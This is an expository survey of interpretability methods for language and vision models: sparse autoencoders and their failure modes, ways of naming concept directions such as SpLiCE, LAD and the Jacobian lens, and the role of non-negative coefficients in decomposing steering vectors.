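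*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Their values are 0.5, 1 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions and largely cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The paper's optimal SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the second feature look weaker than the first, although its original value was twice as large. No encoder could determine the original values from this activation alone, because feature values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation.

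Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE can fully recover the features if they are so rare that hardly any two are active together. The proof covers a simplified SAE with equal encoder and decoder weights, no offsets and no sparsity penalty. For less sparse features, they propose giving less weight to errors in dimensions where many features overlap. They report that this made the latents more interpretable, but reweighting can't recover information that the network lost when two features cancelled.

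### The false merge

Sparsity can also select the wrong parts. In the earlier example, suppose the network built (1, 1) from separate French and legal-language features. Both e1 + e2 and 1.41·e3 fit perfectly, but the L1 penalty is 2λ for the correct pair and only 1.41λ for e3, so training favours the wrong answer however small λ is. TopK with k = 1 can't return the correct pair because it allows only one active feature.

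This requires a dictionary that contains e3, but training favors adding it because a part for the combination lowers the L1 by 0.59 whenever French and legal language occur together. *Feature Hedging* cites Till (2024) on this problem, in which an SAE might learn a "red triangle" part although the network only has features for "red" and "triangle". Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own part, but the decomposition would be useless.

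### Absorption and splitting

False merges are especially likely when one feature implies another. The token "short" starts with S, so a network that represents both facts activates both features whenever that token appears. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs tend to add the "starts with S" direction to the part for "short" and leave the separate "starts with S" part inactive on that word. They call this feature absorption.

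Their proof uses a general feature f₁ and a specific feature f₂ that only occurs together with f₁. The two directions are perpendicular and have length one. For any δ between 0 and 1, they set:

- the first latent to detect f₁ − δf₂ and add f₁
- the second latent to detect f₂ and add f₂ + δf₁

If both features are present, the coefficients are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ for every δ. But the sum of the coefficients falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the loss is lowest when the first latent is inactive. The penalty in the proof doesn't account for the merged part's greater length. If it did, it would fall from 2 to 1.41 instead, as it does for French and legal language.

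An experiment confirmed this on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption affected the latents for those two features, while the other two latents stayed correct.

Absorption can also be partial. In another version, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present at strength 1, the general feature's latent had a coefficient of 0.67, compared with 1 when the general feature was present alone. So the presence of another feature can make a coefficient a third too low.

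To look for absorption in real models, the researchers asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word and applied Gemmascope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents to its residual stream. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on labelled activations. On average, no SAE's letter latents performed as well as the probes.

In layer 3 of the model, one latent looked like a good detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is at most 1, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for forms of that word was active instead. The second latent's part pointed only slightly in the probe's "starts with S" direction, with about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. Its coefficient, however, was about five times the main latent's usual value, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

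An ablation experiment supported this account. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from that latent. The activation therefore contained the information that the word starts with S, and the model used it, but anyone reading the coefficient of the "starts with S" latent would have concluded that the information was absent.

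Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including TopK SAEs, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test only counts cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over. The test also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token position.

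Feature splitting, where one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE, is less harmful. For example, "maths" might split into "algebra" and "geometry". In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, one SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". Someone who knows about both latents can use them together, but no single coefficient gives the amount of "starts with L", and a larger dictionary might divide the feature differently.

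### Hedging

Making the SAE smaller reduces absorption but causes what Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging. They found that if an SAE has too few latents for all the features, its parts pick up pieces of the features that have no latent. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

One of their examples is an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature occurs alone 30% of the time, both occur together 10% of the time, and the second never occurs alone. If the part points along the first feature, it misses the second 10% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the part by about 17° towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.07, so the SAE reconstructs the data better with a part that matches neither feature.

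If two features tend not to occur together, the part picks up a negative amount of the missing one. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help there, but a strong penalty did prevent hedging between features with a weak positive correlation.

To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to each and trained for another 250 million. They then measured how far the original latents had moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions and with a copy of the SAE that had no new latents. If the original latents had been free of other features, adding new latents should have removed nothing from them. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

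In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. Of the original latents, the one that changed most along the new latent's direction was for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use. The "rel" latent had apparently contained some of the narrower concept of style sheet links.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their early latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so a general latent can't easily stay off on inputs where a specific latent fires. But they make hedging worse, because the first 128 latents are in effect a very narrow SAE.

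Absorption subtracts the specific feature from what the general latent detects, and hedging adds it. The researchers could make these two errors roughly cancel by adjusting how much each level counts in the loss. On artificial data with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents. In Gemma-2-2B, they used five levels and gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, though not on one that measures the removal of spurious concepts. They don't expect one set of weights to fix every latent, because the right balance differs between features.

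### Choosing L0

Every SAE also needs a target for L0, the average number of active latents. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs set it directly, while L1 and JumpReLU SAEs control it through a penalty weight. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low corrupts the dictionary. Researchers often treat it instead as a preference between fewer active latents and a smaller error.

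One experiment used synthetic data built from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with correlations between features and an average of 11 active at once. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 (the average number of parts active per input) of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 18, some parts were mixtures but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every part was a mixture.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than an SAE built from the *true* features (4.88), so anyone choosing between them by sparsity and error would have rejected the correct one. When only five parts may be active but 11 features are present, parts that each cover several correlated features give a lower error. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, an SAE was started from the correct answer with its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away.

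The errors caused by too low an L0 were also hard to undo. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training still found the true features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong parts. This suggests starting with a high L0 if the right value is unknown.

For real models, the researchers propose measuring how much the parts overlap by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between every pair. This average should rise if the parts are mixtures of the same correlated features. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also did best at roughly that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their parts may be mixtures.

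The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. In the absorption study, which used different SAEs, letter latents in Gemma-2-2B were cleanest at an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer. The overlap measure assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say it is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, and recommend using it with other tests.

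There may be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed, which suggests that L0 was too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU can give each latent its own threshold, and the researchers suspect this is why it did much better than BatchTopK on the classification tasks at high L0.

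## Where do the names of the parts come from?

Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders return parts without names, so a reader cannot interpret a coefficient of 3.2 on part 4,217 until someone works out what that part represents. Researchers can find the parts first and label them afterwards, or they can start with a dictionary of named parts and fit only the coefficients. Labels added afterwards may describe their parts badly, while a dictionary chosen in advance may include parts that match nothing in the network and omit things the network represents.

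### Labelling parts after finding them

Language models label the parts in large dictionaries. One model reads the inputs on which a part has its highest coefficients and writes a short description, such as "days of the week". A second model uses the description to predict how strongly the part will respond to new text. The description's score can be the correlation between predicted and actual coefficients, or the share of examples on which the second model correctly predicts whether the part is active.

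These two scores can favour different labels. Suppose a part responds to six words as follows, and the second model predicts either 10 or 0 for each word:

| Word | Actual coefficient | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "dates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| March | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 1990 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

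"Days of the week" has a correlation of 0.92 with the actual coefficients, compared with only 0.74 for "dates", because correlation depends most on the largest values. But "dates" correctly predicts whether the part is active on each of the six words, while "days of the week" does so for only four. A labeller who sees only the strongest examples, Monday and Tuesday, will choose the narrower label. It would then be wrong to read the coefficient of 2 on "March" as a moderate amount of "days of the week".

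The strongest examples also can't reveal where a part fails to respond. The "starts with S" latent in the absorption study had a sensible label and was silent on "short". To catch such cases, a test needs examples that someone has chosen for the concept, whatever the part's coefficient on them. (Scores also need a comparison with those of random directions.)

A further problem with image classifiers is that one part may cover different things in different pictures. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) shows a part from an unnamed factorisation that attaches to a different region of an electric guitar in each image, so a label based on one picture doesn't apply to the next.

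A label can also be true of the image without explaining the network's decision. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives the example of Text-To-Concept, which matches a classifier's activations for a whole image with text. For a picture that the classifier had labelled as a cat, Text-To-Concept returned "cushions", which were in the picture but weren't the reason for the prediction. The paper's own method isolates the features that matter to the decision before naming them, and in such a case it returns "whisker spots".

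### Directions named after their examples

Researchers name some directions after the examples used to produce them. The difference-in-means method can produce a vector for desperation by subtracting the average activation on text that doesn't express desperation from the average on text that does. For a trait such as flattery, the two sets of examples might be a model's replies when told to flatter and when told not to. Shafran and colleagues used the method as a baseline for steering, and Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used such vectors to study emotion concepts in Claude.

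A name based on the contrast between two sets of examples can be wrong if the sets also differ in some other way. The earlier parts were e1 = (1, 0) for French, e2 = (0, 1) for legal language and e3 = (0.71, 0.71) for French legal text. If all the French examples are contracts, with activations of (1, 1), and the comparison examples are casual English at (0, 0), the difference is (1, 1). It points along e3, but the researcher would name it "French". Comparing French contracts with English contracts at (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which is e1.

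### Separate projections are not a decomposition

Projecting an activation onto a named direction of length one measures how much the two overlap. This is quick to do for every named direction, but if the directions overlap with each other, the projections count the same content several times and can't be read as separate amounts.

For the activation (1, 0), which is pure e1, the two approaches give:

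| | e1 | e2 | e3 | Weighted sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate projections | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Joint non-negative fit | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |

The projections include 0.71 of the absent e3, so their sum overshoots the activation, as the raw overlaps did in the autoencoder example. A joint fit chooses all the coefficients together so that the weighted sum of the directions matches the activation. Since e1 accounts for the whole activation, the coefficient of e3 is zero. The coefficients must be non-negative here too, because 1.41·e3 − e2 also equals (1, 0).

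Projections and joint fits agree when the directions are perpendicular. Directions for related emotions, such as fear and desperation, probably aren't perpendicular, so an activation that scores highly on both may contain only one of them. Projections are still useful for comparing activations. If the score for desperation rises between two prompts, the activation's component along that direction has increased, though a related feature could be the cause.

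### SpLiCE: a dictionary of ordinary words

A joint fit needs a full dictionary. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) builds one from ordinary words. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar output vectors, or embeddings. The embedding of the word "dog" should therefore point in roughly the same direction as the embeddings of dog pictures, so it can serve as a part that already has a name.

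The SpLiCE dictionary has 15,000 such parts, which come from the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions. Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates, including phrases that added little to the average of their two words. CLIP's embeddings have only 512 dimensions, so every image still has infinitely many decompositions. SpLiCE chooses among them by minimising

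‖x − Dz‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁, with z ≥ 0

Here x is the image's embedding and D holds the embeddings of the words. The method learns only z, which has between 5 and 20 non-zero coefficients for a typical image.

SpLiCE can't use CLIP's embeddings directly because CLIP puts images and texts in different regions of the space. Suppose a picture of a dog has the embedding (1, 0, 0.3) and the word "dog" has (0, 1, 0.3). The third entry represents their shared meaning, while the first two only distinguish images from text. The best coefficient for "dog" in a fit to the picture is then only 0.08. If the average image is (1, 0, 0) and the average text is (0, 1, 0), subtracting the matching average from each embedding leaves (0, 0, 0.3) for both. SpLiCE subtracts these averages, rescales every vector to length one and then runs the fit.

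The L1 penalty shrinks the amounts, as it does in autoencoders, and here the effect may be large. Bhalla and colleagues report penalties of around 0.2 to 0.3 for most datasets. Taken at face value, a penalty of 0.25 would reduce the true amounts of two perpendicular parts from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.15, so the method may list the right concepts but get their proportions badly wrong.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method's assumption that embeddings add up by placing two images on one blank canvas and rebuilding the joint embedding as a weighted sum of the two separate ones. The best weights for ImageNet pictures were nearly equal, at about 0.48 and 0.45, which supports the assumption. But the cosine between the rebuilt and actual embeddings was only 0.76, so the sum captured slightly less than 60% of the squared length. The cosine for joined captions was higher, at 0.88.

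SpLiCE's reconstructions also preserved meaning better than they matched the original embeddings. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced CLIP's embeddings with the reconstructions, image classification accuracy stayed close to the original. Yet by cosine similarity, the reconstructions were often no better than those from a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the missing part to "noise" unrelated to the image's content. The size of the error alone can't distinguish noise from content that the dictionary lacks words for, and some of the missing part was such content. Many ImageNet classes are species with names such as "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names to the dictionary improved accuracy considerably.

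The decompositions can still be useful. In the CIFAR100 image dataset, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", and a manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. Bhalla and colleagues also deleted "glasses" and "eyewear" from decompositions of celebrity portraits, which reduced accuracy at recognising glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, but accuracy at recognising gender only from 0.97 to 0.96. The coefficients therefore carried much of the information their names suggest, though apparently not all of it.

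### Language-Anchored Decomposition: named coefficients

SpLiCE needs a text network that shares a space with the images. An ordinary image classifier has no such network, so it has no ready-made word vectors for the dictionary. Akash and colleagues' Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD) avoids this problem by naming the coefficients first. In the factorisation A ≈ DY, it fixes the coefficients Y and learns the dictionary D.

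For each class, GPT-4o-mini generates 25 short visual concepts, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. CLIP is then used to measure where each concept appears. The researchers draw a small red circle at one position in the picture, compute the similarity between the marked picture and the phrase "a photo of pointy ears", and repeat this at every position on a grid. This produces a map for each concept. LAD uses these maps as Y and fits non-negative parts D to best reconstruct the classifier's own activations at the same positions. For a new image, it keeps D and fits new non-negative coefficients, so the amounts a user sees come from the classifier's activations and not directly from CLIP.

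Akash and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet classes with the ResNet34 classifier. Higher is better for both the insertion score, which measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important parts are put back, and the deletion score, which measures how much it worsens as they are removed.

| Method | Coefficients while learning the parts | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
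| LAD | Fixed maps from CLIP | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| NMF on the same activations | Learned | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| CRAFT | Learned | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | Learned, while preserving predictions | 0.952 | 0.939 |

Akash and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that language steers the method towards parts that matter to the classifier. But the size of the benefit depends on the baseline. CRAFT is also a form of NMF without names, and LAD's lead over it in deletion is 0.09 instead of 0.40. FACE has no names either and does better than LAD, but on photographs of the retina LAD had the best deletion score, with 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE.

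None of these scores measures whether the names are correct. Swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after the fit would leave every number in the table unchanged. Concepts that occupy the same region, such as a cat's nose and whiskers, also have similar maps, so the fit has little basis for distinguishing them. And because LAD fits new coefficients to the classifier's activations, a part can end up different from the map it was named after. Akash and colleagues show that the scores change substantially during fitting. They take this as evidence that the classifier's representations determine which concepts survive, but it also weakens the link between a concept's name and its final coefficient.

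(Concept bottleneck models avoid the labelling step by predicting named concepts before the output, but their builders have to train a new predictor, which is no longer the model that they set out to explain.)

### The Jacobian lens: one direction per word

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) name directions in the residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the model's own vocabulary. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds the direction at a given layer that would make the model more likely to produce a given token, now or later in the text.

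A small change to the activation at one layer and position passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream there and at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect for very small changes. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final residual stream per unit of change in entry j of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

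J = average of ∂x(final layer, position t′) / ∂x(this layer, position t), with t′ ≥ t

The average is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from influences that promote it in one particular context. The model has a matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. If u is the matrix's row for a token, that token's J-lens vector is Jᵀu, the direction at the earlier layer that raises the token's score fastest on average. An older method, the logit lens, omits the Jacobian and uses u itself, as if all layers used the same coordinates.

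The simplest way to read an activation is to rank all tokens by their overlap with it. Up to a rescaling, this projects the activation onto each token's vector separately, so near-synonyms can crowd the top of the list. To get a list of concepts with amounts, Gurnee and colleagues fit the vectors jointly using gradient pursuit, which is related to the matching pursuit described earlier but needs less computation. It repeatedly adds the J-lens vector that overlaps most with the unexplained part of the activation, then adjusts all the coefficients while keeping them non-negative. It stops after adding k vectors.

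Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything that a sum of at most k token vectors, with non-negative weights, can produce. They usually set k to 25 or less because they found that about 25 vectors were meaningfully active at once, but they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so without the limit on k, these sums could cover the entire residual stream.

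The J-space part of an activation accounted for at most 10% of the variance at any layer. The autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, which had no fixed limit on the number of parts, accounted for at least 65%. Gurnee and colleagues don't regard the low figure as a failure, since they were looking only for what the model is ready to put into words. But a list of 25 words with coefficients therefore describes only a small share of the activation.

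### What the J-space does and does not contain

The words can be informative. In one test, the model had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the top J-lens token at many layers was "orange". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared at later layers. None of these words was in the sentence the model was copying.

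The list can also omit concepts the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the top J-lens tokens. It did appear when they asked what part of speech would come next. The information must have been in the activations in both cases, so a word's absence from the J-space is weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept.

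Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find out which part of a representation the model uses when it reports a concept. They made a vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit with k = 16 to split each vector into a J-space component, with a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder with the other 93% or so.

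They asked the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the concept it had chosen for another one from the same category, using different vectors for the swap. The new concept reached the model's top five outputs in:

- 88% of trials with pure J-lens vectors
- 59% with the J-space components of the concept vectors
- 5% with the remainders

When they also prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space at later layers, its effect on this test fell to zero.

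The 88% is the least surprising result, because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that promote words. The comparison between 59% and 5% is more informative, since it shows that most of a concept's representation has little influence on whether the model names it. But Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the changes to the same size, so the comparison doesn't show that the J-space component has this effect at its natural size. With 6–7% of the variance, that component is only about a quarter as long as the full vector. The test also covers only naming. In another experiment, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading Spanish text, and the model said the text was French but continued it in Spanish.

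### Replications and outside commentary

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments on the study from outside researchers invited by Anthropic. They include two neuroscientists, four researchers who work on AI consciousness and welfare, and Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Much of their discussion concerns consciousness, but some of it bears on whether the J-space gives the right concepts in the right amounts.

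Dehaene and Naccache suspect that 25 active concepts is too high a count, because several tokens may describe aspects of the same object or scene. They report that later analyses found one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. If so, the number of non-zero coefficients isn't the number of concepts, and the amount of one idea may be split among the coefficients of several words.

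Nanda believes the core claims and reproduced some results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. He failed to replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments, which he thinks may be due to experimental error or a weaker model. He expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

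The J-lens did badly on much smaller models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 is an old and weak model, so this doesn't refute the results for Claude, but it is a reason not to assume that the J-lens works on every network.

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changed how the J-lens computes the Jacobian. Their R-lens leaves the forward pass unchanged but modifies how gradients are calculated in the backward pass, so that fewer errors accumulate. They report clearer readings in early layers and some relevant concepts that the J-lens missed. According to the documentation in Hugging Face's *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the R-lens still has one direction per token, so it changes the named directions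 without adding new names.

### Who did what to whom?

Even a correct list of concepts leaves out how they are related. If the list contains "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive", either the model or the user could be planning the deception, and anyone monitoring an AI system would want to know which. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space contains this information.

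They wrote sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, in which either one could be the person acting. They varied the word order and grammar separately from the roles, so that the person mentioned first was not always the one acting. They then trained linear probes to tell from an activation which role a person had. One probe saw the full residual stream, another saw only the J-space component (k = 16), and a third saw what was left after subtracting that component. As a control, a fourth probe saw the activation's projection onto 16 random dimensions. Accuracy at the end of the sentence, where guessing would give 0.50, was:

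| Model | J-space component | Random subspace | Remainder without the J-space component | Full residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.573 | 0.589 | 0.949 | 0.975 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

On all three models, 16 random dimensions contained more accessible information about roles than the 16 named parts did, although the difference was under 0.02 on both Gemma models. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the random dimensions stay the same for every sentence while the J-space fit chooses new parts each time. That is less likely to explain the much larger gap between the J-space and the remainder, which the lens discards and which contained almost all the information about roles.

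The probes did worse than chance on pairs of people that were not in their training data, with an accuracy of about 0.28 from the full stream. They had apparently learned something specific to each pair, so their high scores don't show that the models have one general direction for "the person acting".

Dawlah and colleagues also intervened on the models, with less clear results. On two of the three models, pushing an activation along a direction for roles changed which person the model named, but it changed the model's assignment of roles no more than a control push along the direction of someone not in the sentence. This null result is weak evidence because a check on the editing method failed. Swapping "doctor" for "nurse" with J-lens vectors should have changed the answer, but it moved the relevant probability by less than 0.005 on every model. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts at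 all token positions, whereas Dawlah and colleagues edited a single layer and position, which may explain the difference.

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active J-lens directions at the token for the person in question lowered accuracy on roles from 0.99 to 0.74, while removing random directions did almost no damage specific to roles. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.74, but the comparison task did not meet the conditions for attributing the loss to roles. Qwen showed no damage specific to roles. So the J-space can matter for working out who did what, at least in one model, even though a probe can't read the answer from its contents.

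### Concepts without a name

A decomposition can only use the components in its dictionary. If e1 is removed from the earlier dictionary, the best non-negative fit to (1, 0) with e2 and e3 is 0.71·e3, so ordinary French text now appears as French legal text. The error is (0.5, −0.5), whose squared length is half that of the activation. An error this large would normally be a warning that something is missing, but it would go unnoticed in the J-space, where more than 90% of the variance is always left over.

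SpLiCE did something similar with pictures of curly-coated retrievers, a breed whose name has too many words for the dictionary. It returned "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues consider this an excellent description of a black retriever with curly fur. It is accurate for someone who already knows what the picture shows, but anyone else could reasonably conclude that it contained a poodle. If a missing concept is perpendicular to every named part, the fit can't approximate it with related words, and the concept remains in the error.

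For the J-lens, the dictionary depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Nanda notes that many models have no single token for twenty-two, although they may well have a direction for it. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases, and when he and his colleagues applied the J-lens to Qwen on puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text, they found single tokens that mean "what does it mean". Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun, although he describes the finding as preliminary. He suspects that English models represent the same thing but have no single token for it.

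A larger dictionary helps with some of these cases. The template lens that Hugging Face hosts for Qwen3.6-27B has directions for more than 13,000 words and phrases, including "ice cream", "New Zealand" and "what this means". It scores each direction separately by its cosine with the activation, so related phrases can all score highly when only one applies.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, don't use a dictionary. One language model describes an activation in free text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A sentence isn't limited to single tokens and can express "the user plans to deceive the model" without confusing the roles. But it contains no coefficients to show how much of each concept is present, and a plausible sentence may include claims that the activation doesn't support. Dawlah and colleagues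 suggest running these autoencoders on their role test to find out whether the loss of roles is specific to methods like the J-lens or affects any method that turns activations into words.

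## What does non-negativity gain and lose?

Most of the methods described so far forbid negative coefficients. This suits a statement such as "this activation contains some French", because a text can't contain a negative amount of French. It suits a temperature that can be above or below normal less well, or a vector that is the difference between two activations.

### Present or absent

The simplest argument for non-negativity is that most concepts are either absent or present to some degree, so their natural scale starts at zero. Unlike "hot", concepts such as "tiger" and "Golden Gate Bridge" have no opposite. If a method returned −2 for "tiger", a reader couldn't tell whether the picture shows the opposite of a tiger or the method subtracted some tiger to correct for another component.

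Another argument for non-negativity, illustrated by the moustache example, is that parts can't cancel each other out. This is fully true only for NMF, because the parts in SAEs and semi-NMF can have negative entries.

A third argument for non-negativity is that a network in superposition may store two unrelated features in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' small networks did. Suppose a network represents French along (1, 0) and cooking along (−1, 0). With a single signed part named "French", an English recipe at (−1, 0) would contain −1 units of French. With two non-negative parts, it would contain one unit of cooking. Both decompositions are exact and have one non-zero coefficient of size 1, so comparing their error and sparsity would not show that the second is right.

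### Non-negative sums fill a cone

The cone of all sums of e1 = (1, 0), e2 = (0, 1) and e3 = (0.71, 0.71) with non-negative coefficients is the quarter of the plane where both entries are zero or greater. With signed coefficients, the same parts can produce every point in the plane.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* describes CRAFT, SAEs and concept bottleneck models as different ways of choosing a cone. A method can recover a direction found by another method only if that direction lies in the first method's cone. The paper uses this to test whether a few of an SAE's parts add up to the concepts that a bottleneck model learned from human labels. Without the limit to a few parts, the test would mean little, because the cone of a large dictionary may contain every direction.

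The activation (1, −1) lies outside the example cone. The best non-negative fit is e1 with a coefficient of 1, which leaves a residual of (0, −1) containing half of the activation's squared length. With signed coefficients, e1 − e2 reproduces the activation exactly. If the second axis has two meaningful directions, a non-negative dictionary needs a separate part for each, e2 and −e2.

A cone can also cover the whole plane without such pairs. If we add the single part e4 = (−0.71, −0.71), then 2·e1 + 1.41·e4 equals (1, −1). The error is zero, but the amount of French has risen from 1 to 2. A large SAE may therefore reconstruct signed data well and give misleading amounts.

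The effect of non-negativity also depends on where zero lies. If the offset b is (0, −1), then (1, −1) is b + e1, which needs no negative coefficient. SpLiCE sets its zero point by subtracting the average image. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in 2% of images and is absent from the rest. After the subtraction, its value is 0.98 where it is present and −0.02 where it is absent, so forbidding negative coefficients loses little. If the concept appears in half of the images, the values are 0.5 and −0.5. The fit then gives the concept half its original strength where it is present and leaves an error where it is absent.

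SAEs learn their offset, which can solve this problem for concepts that are either present or absent. It doesn't help much with temperature. Setting zero at the coldest possible value would make every coefficient non-negative, but the latent would then be active on almost every input that mentions temperature, including room temperature, and the sparsity penalty discourages that.

### Opposites on one axis

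Zhu and colleagues consider non-negativity a basic flaw of current SAEs because many concepts have two directions, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. They cite word vectors, where king − man + woman lands close to queen. A non-negative SAE must represent such a concept with two latents with opposite directions, or lose one side of it.

Using two latents in this way is called sign splitting. Any signed coefficient z can be written as

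z = max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0)

so a part d with coefficient −3 does the same work as a part −d with coefficient 3. Only one of the two latents needs to be active at a time, so L0 and L1 don't change. Sign splitting therefore loses no accuracy, but it takes up an extra place in the dictionary, and someone who looks up only one of the latents sees half of the axis.

### Steering vectors

The problem is harder to avoid with steering vectors. A steering vector has the same dimensions as an activation, so researchers can run one through an SAE and read off the coefficients. Those who tried this found irrelevant concepts in the results, and the reconstructed vectors often no longer steered the model. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) identifies two reasons.

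Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consented to being less helpful to users on free plans. They added the corrigible answer to one copy of each question and the other answer to a second copy. The steering vector was the average difference between the two copies' activations at the answer token.

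Negative coefficients follow directly from this subtraction. If both activations fit the SAE's equation exactly, then

x₊ − x₋ = (Dz₊ + b) − (Dz₋ + b) = D(z₊ − z₋)

The difference between two non-negative numbers can be negative. For example, subtracting legal English at (0, 1) from ordinary French at (1, 0) gives (1, −1), which is outside the cone of non-negative vectors.

To see how common this is, Mayne and colleagues decomposed the two activations in each pair separately, using a Gemmascope SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. They subtracted one set of coefficients from the other and averaged the results for each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Of the 100 latents with the largest average differences, between 44 and 58 had a negative difference, depending on the behaviour. An SAE that receives only the steering vector can't return these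 negative values.

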